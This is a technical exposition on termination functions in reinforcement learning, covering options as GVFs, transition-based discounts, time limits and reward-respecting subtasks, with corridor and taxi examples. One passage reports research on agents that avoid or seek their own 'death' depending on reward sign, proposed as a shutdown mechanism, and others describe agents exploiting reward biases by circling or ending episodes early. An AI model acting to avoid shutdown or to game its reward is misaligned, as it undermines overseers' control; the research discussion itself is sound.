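The reward model of an option is a GVF. Its policy is the option's policy, its cumulant is the reward of the main task, its stopping value is 0, and its continuation function is

γ(s) = γ₀(1−β(s))

With these choices, the Bellman equation of a GVF becomes the recursive equation for r(s,o). For the door option, γ is 0.9 outside the doorway and 0 in it. The earlier doorway prediction used the same γ with a cumulant of 1 and came to 2.71, so with a cumulant of −1 the answer is −2.71. The transition model is a collection of GVFs with the same policy and continuation function, one for each state x where the option might stop. The cumulant for x is γ₀β(x) on arrival in x and 0 elsewhere.

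The full value Q(s,o) also includes what happens after the option stops. One step ahead, it satisfies

Q(s,o) = E[ R₁ + γ₀β(S₁)V(S₁) + γ₀(1−β(S₁))Q(S₁,o) ]

The GVF of Sutton and colleagues in the Horde paper has the Bellman equation

v(s) = E[ C₁ + (1−γ(S₁))z(S₁) + γ(S₁)v(S₁) ]

The last terms match if γ(s) = γ₀(1−β(s)), as for the reward model. The middle terms match if (1−γ(s))z(s) = γ₀β(s)V(s), so the stopping value has to be

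z(s) = γ₀β(s)V(s) / (1 − γ₀(1−β(s)))

It would be natural to expect z(s) = V(s), because V(s) is what the agent can expect once the option has stopped. The extra factor is there because the GVF has only one way to end, whereas the option's value has two. If the base discount is read as a chance of stopping, as *Compositional Planning Using Optimal Option Models* (2012) also reads it, nothing counts after that kind of ending, whereas after an option stops, the next option's rewards still count. For γ₀ = 0.9 and β(s) = 0.5, arrival in s has three possible outcomes:

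| On arrival in s | Probability | Value from then on |
|---|---|---|
| the base discount ends the sum | 0.1 | 0 |
| the option stops | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | V(s) |
| the option continues | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | Q(s,o) |

The GVF continues with probability 0.45 and ends with probability 0.55, and its one stopping value has to cover both ways of ending. That value is the probability-weighted average of the values for the two endings, (0.1 × 0 + 0.45 × V(s)) / 0.55, or about 0.82V(s), which matches the formula's result of 0.45V(s)/0.55. Multiplied by the 0.55 chance of ending, it contributes the correct amount, 0.45V(s), to the value. Setting z(s) = V(s) would contribute 0.55V(s), because it counts V(s) even when the base discount has ended the sum.

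Where β(s) = 1, the formula reduces to z(s) = γ₀V(s), and where β(s) = 0, it gives z(s) = 0 if γ₀ < 1. If γ₀ = 1, z(s) equals V(s) wherever the option can stop. Where it can't, the formula gives 0/0, but z(s) isn't needed there because the GVF never ends in those states.

A later definition avoids the fraction. Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, keep the base discount and the stopping probability as separate ingredients of a GVF, with the one-step target

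C₁ + β(S₁)z(S₁) + γ₀(1−β(S₁))v(S₁)

Here z(s) = γ₀V(s) gives the option's value for any β. The factor γ₀ remains because this definition credits the stopping value at the same time as the last cumulant, while V(s) counts only later rewards.

In both forms, the stopping value V(s) depends on the values of all the other options, so it changes whenever the agent revises its estimates or its policy over options. By contrast, the designer of an ordinary GVF can fix the stopping value in advance.

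### White's version, without the base discount

White proves in Proposition 1 that any option can be rewritten as a task in the paper's formalism, where the discount may depend on the whole transition from s to s′. The proof only requires defining the task, which keeps the option's policy, uses the environment's rewards, and has the discount γ(s,a,s′) = 1−β(s′). An interest function, which specifies how much the accuracy of the value matters in each state, replaces the initiation set. White sets it to 1 where the option may start and to 0 elsewhere.

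This discount does not include γ₀. In the corridor, White's task for the door option gives −3 from cell 1, the undiscounted sum of three rewards of −1, whereas the reward model gives −2.71. The two agree in general only if γ₀ is 1. The omission is not a mistake in the proposition, because the definition of an option does not include γ₀. However, an agent cannot insert the value of White's task directly into a plan for a discounted main task. The formalism allows a designer to include the missing factor by setting the discount to γ₀(1−β(s′)).

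The rewritten task also omits V(s). Because the discount is 0 at the doorway, the task's value excludes any reward after the robot gets there. A policy trained on that value would maximise the reward on the way to the doorway, regardless of whether the robot ends up well placed for what comes next. White demonstrates this weakness with a simulated taxi. Finally, the agent can still start the option in a state with an interest of 0. White argues that this would be unwise, because the agent will have learned the policy poorly in such states.

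### Stopping and choosing the same option again

When an option stops and the policy over options immediately picks it again, raising β does not reduce the weight of later rewards. If β were a discount, raising it would always reduce that weight.

Let μ(o|s) be the probability that the policy over options picks o in state s. *Flexible Option Learning* (2021) gives the probability that each option is in control after arrival in a state. For the option that was already running, it is

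1 − β(s) + β(s)μ(o|s)

If μ(o|s) is 1, this equals 1 whatever β(s) is, so the termination function has no effect on what the robot does.

Suppose the door option now also stops with probability 0.5 in cells 2 and 3, and the policy over options always picks it again there. The robot walks to the doorway exactly as before. The reward model for cell 1 changes from −2.71 to −1.65 because a single run of the option now tends to be shorter. The transition model becomes 0.45 for cell 2, about 0.20 for cell 3 and about 0.18 for cell 4. The values of choosing an option again in those cells are 3.12, 4.58 and 6.2. Multiplying each value by its transition weight and summing gives 3.46. Adding the reward of −1.65 gives 1.81, the same value for the door option as before.

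The reward model, taken alone as a GVF, has a different value because its continuation function has changed. The value of the robot's behaviour stays the same because V(s) now includes the rewards that the reward model leaves out.

A termination probability can therefore be a poor guide to how long the robot keeps following the same option. If β(s) is 0.5 everywhere, each run of the option lasts two steps on average. But if the policy over options picks the same option again with probability 0.8 after each termination, the option continues with probability 0.9 at each step and lasts ten steps on average.

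This equivalence holds only for options that depend on the current state alone. An option with a ten-step time limit, for example, restarts its clock whenever the agent picks it, so stopping and restarting it after five steps would let it run for fifteen in total.

### Learning about one termination function while using another

A robot can learn many GVFs with the same policy and different continuation functions from one stream of experience, without correcting for the differences between those functions. The robot behaves the same way whichever γ a prediction uses, but an option's termination function can change its behavior, because an option that stops earlier lets the policy over options switch to another option earlier.

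*Learning with Options that Terminate Off-Policy* (Harutyunyan, Vrancx and colleagues, 2017) uses separate termination functions for acting and learning. The robot's options stop according to a behaviour termination function, ζ(s), while the agent learns the values the options would have under a target termination function, β(s). If β = 0 everywhere, an option's value is the value of following it for ever, and if β = 1 everywhere, it is the value of a policy that chooses an option again at every step.

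The reason for the separation is a conflict between learning speed and the quality of the result. Long options speed up learning because information about rewards travels further in each run, but if the options are imperfect, following them for longer gives a worse result. Harutyunyan and colleagues prove that, for a fixed set of options and a policy over options that always picks the best one, raising the termination probabilities never lowers the values. Much as with interruption, this is because V(s) is at least as high as Q(s,o) for every o under such a policy, so another chance to choose can't lower the value. If the policy over options picks at random, another choice can lower the value, because the agent may abandon a good option halfway.

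Their algorithm, Q(β), works in these steps:

1. The policy over options picks an option, and the robot runs it until it stops according to ζ.
2. For each step of the run, the agent computes an error, the difference between the target R₁ + γ₀[(1−β(S₁))Q(S₁,o) + β(S₁)V(S₁)] and its estimate of Q(S₀,o). The target contains only β, so it doesn't matter whether the option really stopped in S₁.
3. The agent also uses each error to correct its estimates for earlier states in the run. For every state in between, it multiplies the error by γ₀ and by 1 − β(s) + β(s)μ(o|s).

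The factor in step 3 is the probability from *Flexible Option Learning* that the same option is still in control. A later step of the run is relevant to an earlier estimate only to the extent that the robot would still have been following this option under the target termination function. If the policy over options always picks the same option again, the factor is 1 and no correction is needed. Suppose the robot walks from cell 1 to the doorway without stopping, β is 0.5 in cells 2 and 3, and μ(o|s) is 0.8 there. The factor is then 0.9 in each cell, and the error from the last step reaches the estimate for cell 1 with a weight of (0.9 × 0.9)², or about 0.66.

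In this algorithm, 1−ζ affects the speed of learning but not the final values. Its role is like that of λ, the parameter that controls how far back a prediction error can correct earlier estimates. White's proposition puts the same kind of quantity, 1 minus a stopping probability, into the discount, where it changes the values. The two treatments are compatible because White's task counts only the reward until the option stops, while Q(β) also includes V(s) for what comes after.

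Harutyunyan and colleagues first tested Q(β) on a chain of 19 states, with one option that walks to the left end and another that walks to the right end. The policy over options chose between them at random, and the agent estimated their values under various target termination probabilities. Q(β) learned the correct values, apart from a remaining error that the researchers attribute to exploration, and it learned faster when options ran longer during learning. The ordinary algorithm, which assumes that options terminate during learning with the same probabilities as in the target, did worse when options ran longer.

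The second test was a 10-by-10 grid with a reward of 10 in one corner and penalties of 2 along the border. Each of the four options moved the robot in a straight line to the border, so a robot that always finished its options could reach the goal in the fewest possible steps but could not avoid the penalties. Here the options ran to their ends during learning, and Q(β) improved as the target termination probability rose. It was the only method to do better than the best policy over uninterrupted options. The ordinary algorithm never did, whether it used the target termination probability throughout or only after training.

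Results were less clear on a simulated pinball table, where the robot steers a ball past obstacles into a hole and the options lead to badly placed landmarks. Q(β) again did better with longer runs, and it beat the version that learned and acted with the same termination probability. But the ordinary algorithm did about as well when it learned from full-length options and used the shorter ones only in the evaluation. The paper suggests that approximate values may have helped the ordinary algorithm by carrying over what it learned from one part of a run to another. Intermediate target probabilities worked best over training as a whole, and a probability of 1 was slightly ahead only at the end. This fits the paper's warning that its theorem concerns correct values, and that an agent still learning has more chances to make mistakes the more often it chooses.

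In all three experiments, β and ζ were constant probabilities of stopping before an option reached its goal. The theory allows them to vary from state to state, but none of the experiments tested this. The paper also does not prove that Q(β) converges when it learns step by step from experience.

The options in these experiments were fixed in advance. Harutyunyan and colleagues note that options often degenerate when an agent learns them, and suggest that longer target durations might counteract this. But given their convergence results, learning about long options from short runs would probably be slower than learning about short options from long runs.

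## How a termination function changes which behaviour is best

In Q(β), the target termination function determines the values of options whose policies are already fixed. When an agent can still change its policy, the termination function also affects which policy is best. This is the reason for treating it as part of the task, as White does, and the argument has three steps:

1. A task determines which policies are best. If two tasks in the same environment have different best policies, they are different tasks.
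2. Changing only the termination function, while the environment and the rewards stay the same, can change which policies are best.
3. A description that leaves out the termination function can therefore fit two different tasks, so the function belongs in the description.

Suppose the robot starts in cell 3 of the corridor, every step has a reward of −1, and γ is 1 except where the task ends. If only reaching the charger in cell 6 ends the task, the best return is −3, which the robot gets by going right. If reaching cell 1 also ends the task, the best return is −2, which the robot gets by going left. The two tasks differ only in γ(1), which is 1 in the first and 0 in the second.

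If the world doesn't reset when the task ends, the robot is in cell 1 and has to act again. Pressing left against the wall counts as another arrival in cell 1, so it ends the task again and is worth −1. Walking to the charger is worth −5. So the robot stays against the wall and collects −1 at every step forever, even though each of its decisions is optimal for the task as specified. If the designer wanted a charged robot, the mistake is in the termination function, and a better learning algorithm would not fix it.

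An ending that is likely but not certain can have the same effect. Suppose each arrival in cell 1 ends the task with probability p. The robot needs 1/p arrivals on average. From cell 3, the first arrival takes two steps and each later one takes one, so going left takes 1 + 1/p steps on average. That is less than the three steps to the charger if p is above 1/2. Once the robot is in cell 1, staying there takes fewer steps on average than walking to the charger if p is above 1/5.

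Designers routinely choose how a task ends based on the behaviour they want. In *AnyBody* (2025), a set of benchmark tasks for robot arms, a pushing task ends as soon as the object crosses the goal boundary, while a reaching task runs for a fixed time so that the arm has to stay at the target rather than just touch it.

### Reversing the sign of the reward

If every step in the corridor has a reward of +1 instead of −1, the best policy avoids both endings, because an ending stops the robot from collecting more reward. With γ = 1 outside the two end cells, a robot that shuttles between cells 3 and 4 collects reward without limit. With γ = 0.9 outside the end cells, shuttling has a value of 10, compared with 2.71 for walking to the charger and 1.9 for walking to cell 1.

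Changing −1 to +1 adds 2 to every reward. In a task with a constant discount and no endings, adding a constant c to every reward adds c/(1−γ₀) to the value of every policy, so the ranking of policies stays the same. In a task with endings, adding c to every reward adds c times the expected discounted number of steps before the end. That number depends on the policy, so the ranking can change.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, prove a general version of this for an idealised agent that knows the true probabilities of its environment. They define death as the point after which the agent receives no more observations, and show that it is equivalent to entering a state where the reward is 0 for ever. If rewards are never negative and some available action has positive value, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain death.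 If rewards are always negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. They tentatively suggest negative rewards as a safety mechanism, so that an agent would shut itself down once it became capable enough to do so, but they acknowledge that such an agent would itself be a risk.

The same problem affects agents that learn their reward from demonstrations. In adversarial imitation learning, a classifier learns to tell an expert's actions from the agent's, and the agent gets a higher reward for actions the classifier attributes to the expert. If D is the classifier's probability that an action is the expert's, one common reward is −log(1−D), which is never negative, and another is log D, which is never positive. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues point out in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) that the positive version can teach an agent to go round in circles near the expert's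 route, while the negative version can teach it to end the episode early.

In their example, the expert goes from a first state to a second and then to the goal. Suppose the agent steps back from the second state to the first once before completing the route. A fully trained classifier would give a reward of about 0.3 for the first step, 0.48 for the step to the goal and nearly 0 for stepping back. With γ₀ = 0.99, the detour has a return of about 1.06, compared with 0.77 for the expert's route.

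*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls these effects survival bias and termination bias. They can also make a faulty algorithm look good on a task that rewards the same bias. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tests, therefore includes two versions of one three-state world, with every reward +1 in one version and −1 in the other. An algorithm that always ends episodes early will do well when the rewards are −1 and badly when they are +1.

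*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines a function learned from human preferences that fits the preference data equally well whatever constant is added to it. If an agent uses that function as its reward in tasks of varying length, the arbitrary constant can determine whether ending the task is desirable.

Potential-based reward shaping, which is designed to preserve the best policy, can change it when a task has endings. To guide the agent, it adds γ₀Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′, where Φ is any function of the state. Most of these terms cancel along a path, leaving only −Φ at the start and a discounted Φ at the end. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) explains that this final term can change the best policy if episodes end in states with different potentials. In the undiscounted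 corridor with two endings, suppose Φ is 2 at the charger and 0 in the other cells. From cell 3, going right is then worth −3 + 2 = −1 and going left is still worth −2, so the best direction changes from left to right. Setting Φ to 0 wherever the task ends avoids the problem.

### Endings that depend on the transition

A continuation function γ(s) depends only on the state the agent arrives in, but some endings also depend on how it got there. White gives the example of a chain of three states, s₁, s₂ and s₃, where the agent moves left or right with a reward of −1 per step. The episode ends when the agent moves right from s₃, which also returns it to s₁ to start the next episode.

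Moving right from s₃ should be worth −1, because nothing counts after the episode ends. This requires γ(s₁) = 0. But the agent can also reach s₁ in the middle of an episode, by moving left from s₂. The steps that follow should then count in full, which requires γ(s₁) = 1, so no single value of γ(s₁) is right for both cases.

Suppose the policy moves right with probability 0.75, and moving left in s₁ leaves the agent where it is. The correct value of moving left from s₂ is then about −6.04, but setting γ(s₁) to 0 makes it −1. Placing the ending at s₃ doesn't help, because the values would then leave out the last step of the episode for an agent arriving from s₂ and include the next episode for an agent moving right from s₃.

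One solution is to add a fourth state between s₃ and s₁ and set γ to 0 there. White instead lets the discount depend on the whole transition, with γ(s₃, right, s₁) = 0 and a discount of 1 for every other move. White proves that the two approaches can represent the same tasks, but the first may need an extra state for every combination of state, action and next state. With n states and |A| actions, that is up to |A|n² extra states, or 72 for the six-cell corridor, although most of these combinations never occur there.

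The extra states also depend on the task. A robot that learns many predictions with different endings would need a different enlarged set of states for each, which makes it harder for the predictions to share features and computation. With transition-based discounts, they can all use the original states. Such a discount can also express the prediction that a taxi will hit a wall, if the prediction ends whenever a move leaves the taxi where it was.

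But a transition-based discount alone would not fix the corridor task. If only the move from cell 2 to cell 1 ended the task, the robot would gain nothing by pressing left against the wall. It could still step right and back for −2, which is better than −5 for walking to the charger.

### Hard and soft stops in a taxi

White's larger example is a simulated taxi on a 5-by-5 grid, which collects a passenger at one platform and takes them to another. Each step has a reward of −1, except a successful pickup or drop-off, which has a reward of 0. Turning adds a penalty, which is larger for left turns than for right turns, largest for reversing, and doubled when a passenger is on board. The taxi's direction when it reaches the pickup therefore affects the total reward for the rest of the trip.

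White treats the pickup as a subgoal and compares three ways of ending there. A hard stop has a discount of 0. A soft stop has a small positive discount, here 0.1, so a tenth of the later value still counts. Both apply only to the transition in which the taxi picks up the passenger. A state-based stop has a discount of 0 whenever the taxi arrives or remains at the pickup platform with the passenger on board.

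In White's example trip, the soft stop leads to the optimal route, with a total reward of −7.7, while the hard stop leads to a route with a total of −8. Both routes have the same number of moves. With the hard stop, the taxi saves a turn on the way to the passenger but then makes more left turns with the passenger on board.

With the state-based stop, the taxi never delivers the passenger. It picks them up, then drives to the next cell and back indefinitely, because arriving at the platform with a passenger ends the task again. White puts the cost of going back at 2.6, which is less than the cost of driving to the destination. The corridor robot stays in cell 1 for the same reason. A stop on the pickup transition avoids the problem because the taxi can't pick up a passenger who is already inside.

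White also ran each policy for 100 steps, 5,000 times, and included policies learned with a constant discount. The table shows the averages.

| Discount | Completed trips | Extra cost of turns |
|---|---|---|
| soft stop at the pickup transition | 7.74 | 5.54 |
| hard stop at the pickup transition | 7.73 | 5.83 |
| state-based stop | 0.00 | 18.8 |
| constant 0.1 | 0.00 | 2.48 |
| constant 0.3 | 0.02 | 2.49 |
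| constant 0.5 | 0.04 | 2.51 |
| constant 0.6 | 0.03 | 2.49 |
| constant 0.7 | 7.12 | 4.52 |
| constant 0.8 | 7.34 | 4.62 |
| constant 0.9 | 3.52 | 4.57 |
| constant 0.99 | 0.01 | 2.45 |

The soft stop does only slightly better than the hard stop. White gives a margin of 0.03 for both trip counts, which amounts to about 5% lower turning penalties. The state-based stop fails completely, so attaching the ending to the right event matters much more than choosing between 0 and 0.1.

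The comparison with constant discounts is less clear. With a constant 0.8, the taxi completed about 5% fewer trips than with the soft stop, but its turn penalty per trip was lower, about 0.63 compared with 0.72. White says that a constant discount should in theory lead to the same policy as the soft stop, and attributes the poor results to numerical imprecision. The rewards are nearly all negative, so small differences between routes are hard to detect in a long discounted sum. The result for 0.99 therefore reflects the difficulty of computing a policy more than it reflects which policy is best.

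White's theoretical point concerns the value of a policy averaged over the states it visits in the long run. The next state has the same long-run distribution as the current one, so with a constant discount

average value = average reward + γ₀ × average value

The average value is therefore the average reward divided by 1−γ₀. Changing γ₀ rescales the average value of every policy by the same factor, so it cannot change which policy has the highest average value. (It can still change which policy is best from a given starting state.) When the discount varies between transitions, it is not a common factor, so changing it can change which policy has the highest average value. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) recommends avoiding discounts altogether in tasks with a goal, and using costs with a direct physical or monetary meaning, together with explicit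 actions that end the task.

Soft stops have since become a way of imposing constraints on robots. In *CaT* (2024), short for "constraints as terminations", the probability of a pseudo-termination grows with the size of a legged robot's constraint violation. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026), which uses the method to train a spacecraft to capture tumbling objects, notes that when several violations occur at once, only the worst one affects this probability.

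A soft constraint allows trade-offs. If a robot expects a future reward of 100, a violation with a 5% chance of ending the return lowers that expected reward by 5, so the best policy accepts the violation if it gains more than 5. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) makes this point about a lunar robot and contrasts soft constraints with hard ones, under which any violation forfeits all later reward. Both kinds deter violations only if the later rewards are positive on balance, because if they were negative, the robot would gain by breaking a constraint.

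### Can the reward carry the same information?

A critic of the third step could say that a designer doesn't need a separate termination function because the reward can have the same effect. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, explains the standard method, in which an episode ends in an absorbing state that leads only to itself and has a reward of 0. To represent a continuation function this way, the designer makes the process move to the absorbing state with probability 1−γ(s) on arrival in s. The return is then an ordinary sum of rewards.

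This construction changes the environment, which a pseudo-termination must leave unchanged. If the robot continues past the doorway, the designer can instead add a flag to the state that switches on when the task ends and stays on, and set the reward to 0 whenever the flag is on. The corridor then has twelve states instead of six, and the returns are the same as with the continuation function.

Rewards can therefore express any such ending, as the critic says, given enough extra states. But the rule for switching on the flag is the termination function in another form. If the designer makes the flag also switch on in cell 1, the best direction from cell 3 changes from right to left, as before. Using flags also has a practical drawback, because a robot with a thousand predictions would need a thousand of them.

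Absorbing states are still useful when the reward is uncertain. Kostrikov and colleagues correct the bias in imitation learning by adding an explicit absorbing state, marked by an extra variable, and letting the agent learn a reward for it from the demonstrations. Ending an episode is then no longer worth 0 by default. But *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* argues that a task may have several endings, only some of which are successes, and that the agent may then fail to tell them apart.

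Without extra states, a reward and a constant discount can reproduce the best policy but not necessarily the values of other policies. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, proves that for any γ₀ below 1, the following reward makes the original best policy optimal:

R(s,a) = U*(s,a) − γ₀E[U*(S′)]

Here, in the original task, U*(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then acting optimally, and U*(S′) is the best value from the next state. In the corridor with two endings and γ₀ = 0.9, the reward for going left from cell 3 is −2 + 0.9 × 1 = −1.1, and for going right it is −3 + 0.9 × 2 = −1.2. The formula favours going left, but a designer has to solve the original task to specify this reward.

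The constructed reward can also rank other policies wrongly. Pitis imagines a walker on one of three parallel paths along a cliff, who can jump down to a lower path but can't climb back up. Staying forever on the high path is worth 50, on the middle path 0, and on the low path 100. With γ₀ = 0.9, the constructed reward makes the high path worth −30 and the middle path −20, which reverses their order. An agent that never finds the best policy could therefore settle on the middle path even though the high path is better.

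Pitis shows that preferences satisfying seven axioms of rationality can be represented by a reward and a discount that depends on the state and action. This discount can exceed 1 in places, provided the distant future still counts for less and less. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) proves a related theorem with five axioms, in which the discount depends on the transition and lies between 0 and 1. If we accept the axioms, these results support White's choice to specify a discount function alongside the reward.

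### True endings and time limits on training

Researchers often stop a training episode after a fixed number of steps so that the agent can restart elsewhere and gain more varied experience. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes these cutoffs from time limits that are part of the task. Confusing the two amounts to using the wrong termination function.

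If the time limit is part of the task, the agent needs to know how much time is left. "Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning" gives an example in which an agent can wait in a state with no reward or jump to another state for a reward of 1. After jumping, it is trapped and receives a penalty of 1 at every further step. The best policy is to wait until the last step and then jump. Without a clock, the agent can't tell the last step from the others, and if the episode lasts more than one step, its best feasible policy is never to jump.

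If a time limit exists only for training, the return should continue past it. The target for temporal-difference learning is only the last reward at a true ending, but it should still be R + γ₀V(S′) when the limit cuts off an episode in state S′. Pardo and colleagues call this partial-episode bootstrapping.

Suppose training episodes in the corridor last at most two steps and start in random cells, and only the charger ends the task. If the agent treats the time limit as the end of the task, going left and going right from cell 3 both seem worth −2 when it starts there. If it bootstraps instead, it learns from other episodes that cell 4 is worth −2, so going right from cell 3 is worth −3. It can learn this correct value even though no episode lasts three steps.

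Pardo and colleagues compare three agents on a small grid with a reward of 50 at one goal and 20 at another. Each move carries a penalty of 1, waiting carries none, and episodes last three steps. The standard agent, which doesn't observe the remaining time and treats the time limit as termination, always heads for the nearest goal, even when it has too little time to get there. An agent that observes the remaining time waits if it can't reach a goal. An agent that bootstraps at the limit heads for the larger reward from anywhere on the grid, which is the best policy when there is no limit.

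The same contrast appeared in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to move forward. When the limit was part of the task and the robot knew the remaining time, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end. This is a good policy for covering distance in a fixed time, but the robot would fall over if the simulation continued. With bootstrapping, a robot trained on episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps.

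White's transition-based discounts don't replace this correction, because they set the discount to 0 on the move to the next episode. At a training limit, the agent should instead apply the usual discount to the value of the state where the episode stopped, rather than the new starting state.

Some interruptions, however, belong to the task even though the designer didn't choose them. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, consider an automated car whose passenger may take over if the ride becomes uncomfortable. The agent has to learn the probability of interruption from its environment, and their method includes the learned probability in the discount. The car can collect the necessary data if it resumes training after each interruption, but not if the first interruption is permanent. Martin and colleagues prove that when termination is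 permanent, AIXI, a theoretical agent able to learn any computable environment, becomes ever more certain that its own course of action is safe, even when it isn't, because all its experience comes from times when it survived.

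## Subtasks that pay a value for stopping

In most of the tasks so far, a designer decided where the task ends. A designer can instead use the stopping value z(s) from the definition of a GVF to specify what stopping is worth in each state, and let the agent work out where to stop. In each state it reaches, the agent compares z(s) with the value it expects from continuing.

### Solving for the stopping point

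Let v(s) be the best value the agent can achieve from s if it takes at least one more action. The optimal-stopping equation is

v(s) = maxₐ E[ R₁ + max( z(S₁), γ₀v(S₁) ) | S₀ = s, A₀ = a ]

The outer maximum picks the action, and the inner one decides whether to stop on arrival. The agent receives the stopping value together with the last reward, so γ₀ multiplies only v. The termination function follows from the solution:

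β(s) = 1 if z(s) ≥ γ₀v(s), and β(s) = 0 otherwise

Someone selling a house has the same problem, and should accept an offer once it is at least as good as what they can expect from waiting. The probability of stopping never needs to be between 0 and 1, because either stopping or continuing is always at least as good as the other.

Suppose every step in the corridor has a reward of −1 and γ₀ is 1. Stopping is worth 10 at the charger in cell 6, z(4) at the doorway in cell 4, and 0 in the other cells. The table gives the value of continuing from each cell for three choices of z(4).

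| Cell | z(4) = 6 | z(4) = 9 | z(4) = 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
| 2 | 6 | 7 | 11 |
| 3 | 7 | 8 | 12 |
| 4 (doorway) | 8 | 8 | 11 |
| 5 | 9 | 9 | 12 |
| 6 (charger) | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| The robot stops in | cell 6 | cells 4 and 6 | cell 4 |

Walking the two steps from the doorway to the charger is worth −2 + 10 = 8, so the robot walks through the doorway if z(4) = 6 and stops there if z(4) = 9. A robot that starts in cell 1 switches from stopping at the charger to stopping at the doorway when z(4) reaches 8. Once z(4) exceeds 12, even a robot that starts at the charger does better by walking back to the doorway.

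The stopping point also moves if the rewards change. If each of the two steps beyond the doorway had a reward of −3 instead of −1, continuing from the doorway would be worth only 4, and the robot would stop there even with z(4) = 6. A designer who had written β by hand would then have to change it.

### Keeping the main task's reward

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) had already attached values to stopping, but only in a fixed set of states where the option must stop. The values determine which of these states the option heads for, but the designer decides where it can end. In one experiment, stopping in a room's target hallway was worth 1 and stopping in its other hallway was worth 0. The agent acted at random, and its estimates approached the correct values.

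In their 2022 paper on reward-respecting subtasks, Sutton and colleagues let the agent choose the stopping states as well. A subtask is reward-respecting if its cumulant is the main task's reward and its stopping value depends on the estimated main-task value of the state where the option stops. The paper focuses on subtasks that also pay a bonus for stopping in states where a particular feature is high.

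The agent estimates the value of a state as a weighted sum of its features, V(s) = w₁x₁(s) + w₂x₂(s) + …. The subtask for feature i has the stopping value

zᵢ(s) = V(s) + (w̄ᵢ − wᵢ)xᵢ(s)

The bonus weight w̄ᵢ is one of the highest values the weight wᵢ takes over time. The formula gives the value the state would have if feature i's weight were currently w̄ᵢ. Its second term, the stopping bonus, is 0 wherever the feature is 0.

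The stopping value is optimistic because the agent will use the option for planning. An option is useful to a planner only if it is the best choice in at least one state, so it should collect plenty of reward on the way and end somewhere that is at least sometimes valuable. If a feature's weight never changed, the agent could learn the feature's contribution to the value once and would not need to plan for it again. When the weight does change, an agent that has learned in advance how to attain the feature can use that option once the feature becomes valuable.

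Suppose the main task in the corridor is to reach the charger, with a value of 10 on arrival, so that cells 1 to 6 have main-task values of 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. If z(s) equals these values in every cell, each step towards the charger gives a reward of −1 and raises the stopping value by 1, so stopping and continuing are equally good in every cell before the charger. Since the rule stops at ties, the option stops after a single action wherever it starts. Sutton and colleagues rule out this choice of z because the subtask would approximate the main task, and solving it would probably add nothing new.

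Adding a bonus of 1 at the doorway raises z(4) to 9. In cell 3, stopping is then worth 7 and going on is worth −1 + 9 = 8. In cells 1 and 2, going on is also better by 1, because an option that stops there misses the bonus. The option therefore runs until it reaches the doorway, where stopping is worth 9 and going on is worth 8. It keeps running until then because the bonus is available only in some states. A bonus of 1 in every cell would bring back the ties, and the option would again stop after one action.

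### Stopping values that fail

Without discounting, an option stops everywhere if no move raises the stopping value z by more than the move's penalty. Adding the same amount to z in every cell doesn't change where the option stops, as long as it is certain to stop eventually. Adding 100, for example, also adds 100 to the value of continuing, because the robot collects the extra 100 whenever it stops.

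With discounting, the level of z does matter, because waiting reduces the stopping value. Suppose γ₀ is 0.9, and z is 10 at the charger and 0 elsewhere. The robot walks to the charger from every cell. If the designer adds 100 to z everywhere, stopping in cell 5 is worth 100, while going on to the charger is worth 0.9 × (−1 + 110) = 98.1. The robot now stops in every cell, as it would with any addition of 81 or more.

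Stopping values can also be too low for the option ever to stop. With γ₀ = 0.9 and a reward of −1 per step, running for ever is worth −10, or −9 after the discount for one step. If z is −20 everywhere, the option never stops. If the reward is +1 per step, running for ever is worth 10, so the robot would not stop either if z(4) = 8 at the doorway and z = 0 elsewhere. Sutton and colleagues obtain the main task by setting the value of stopping to minus infinity.

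A reward-respecting subtask has another weakness, which is that its stopping value includes estimates. Suppose the doorway bonus is 1 and the agent wrongly estimates the main-task value of cell 2 as 9 instead of 6. Continuing from cell 2 to the doorway is worth −2 + 9 = 7, less than the estimated 9 for stopping, so the option stops two cells early until the agent corrects its estimate.

### Learning the policy and the stopping rule together

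The agent doesn't need separate parameters for termination, because it can compute β from z and its current estimate of v. For each subtask, the learning algorithm of Sutton and colleagues goes through these steps after every action:

1. It compares z(S₁) with the estimate v(S₁) and sets β(S₁) to 1 if z(S₁) is at least as high, and to 0 otherwise.
2. It computes the error δ = R₁ + β(S₁)z(S₁) + γ₀(1−β(S₁))v(S₁) − v(S₀).
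3. It uses the error to correct the estimate v(S₀).
4. It uses the same error to adjust the policy. If the action turned out better than expected, the policy becomes more likely to choose it.

For example, suppose the robot steps from cell 3 to the doorway in cell 4, where z is 9, and its current estimates are v(3) = 5 and v(4) = 6. Since 9 is more than 6, β(4) is 1. The target is −1 + 9 = 8 and the error is 3, so the agent raises its estimate for cell 3 and makes moving right from there more likely. The stopping rule improves as the estimates do, because it compares z with them.

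The paper's rule compares z(s) with v(s), whereas the optimal-stopping equation compares z(s) with γ₀v(s). They can lead to different decisions when stopping and continuing are almost equally good, but the paper uses γ₀ = 0.99, so the thresholds differ by only 1%.

Steps 3 and 4 include the usual off-policy correction, since the agent moved at random in the experiments.

### What the planning experiments found

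The first test was a grid world of two rooms with a hallway between them. The robot starts in one room and receives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal in the other. A penalty area lies between the start and the hallway. Each step in that area has a reward of −1, and all other steps have a reward of 0. The best route goes around the penalty area and is worth 0.99¹⁷, or about 0.843.

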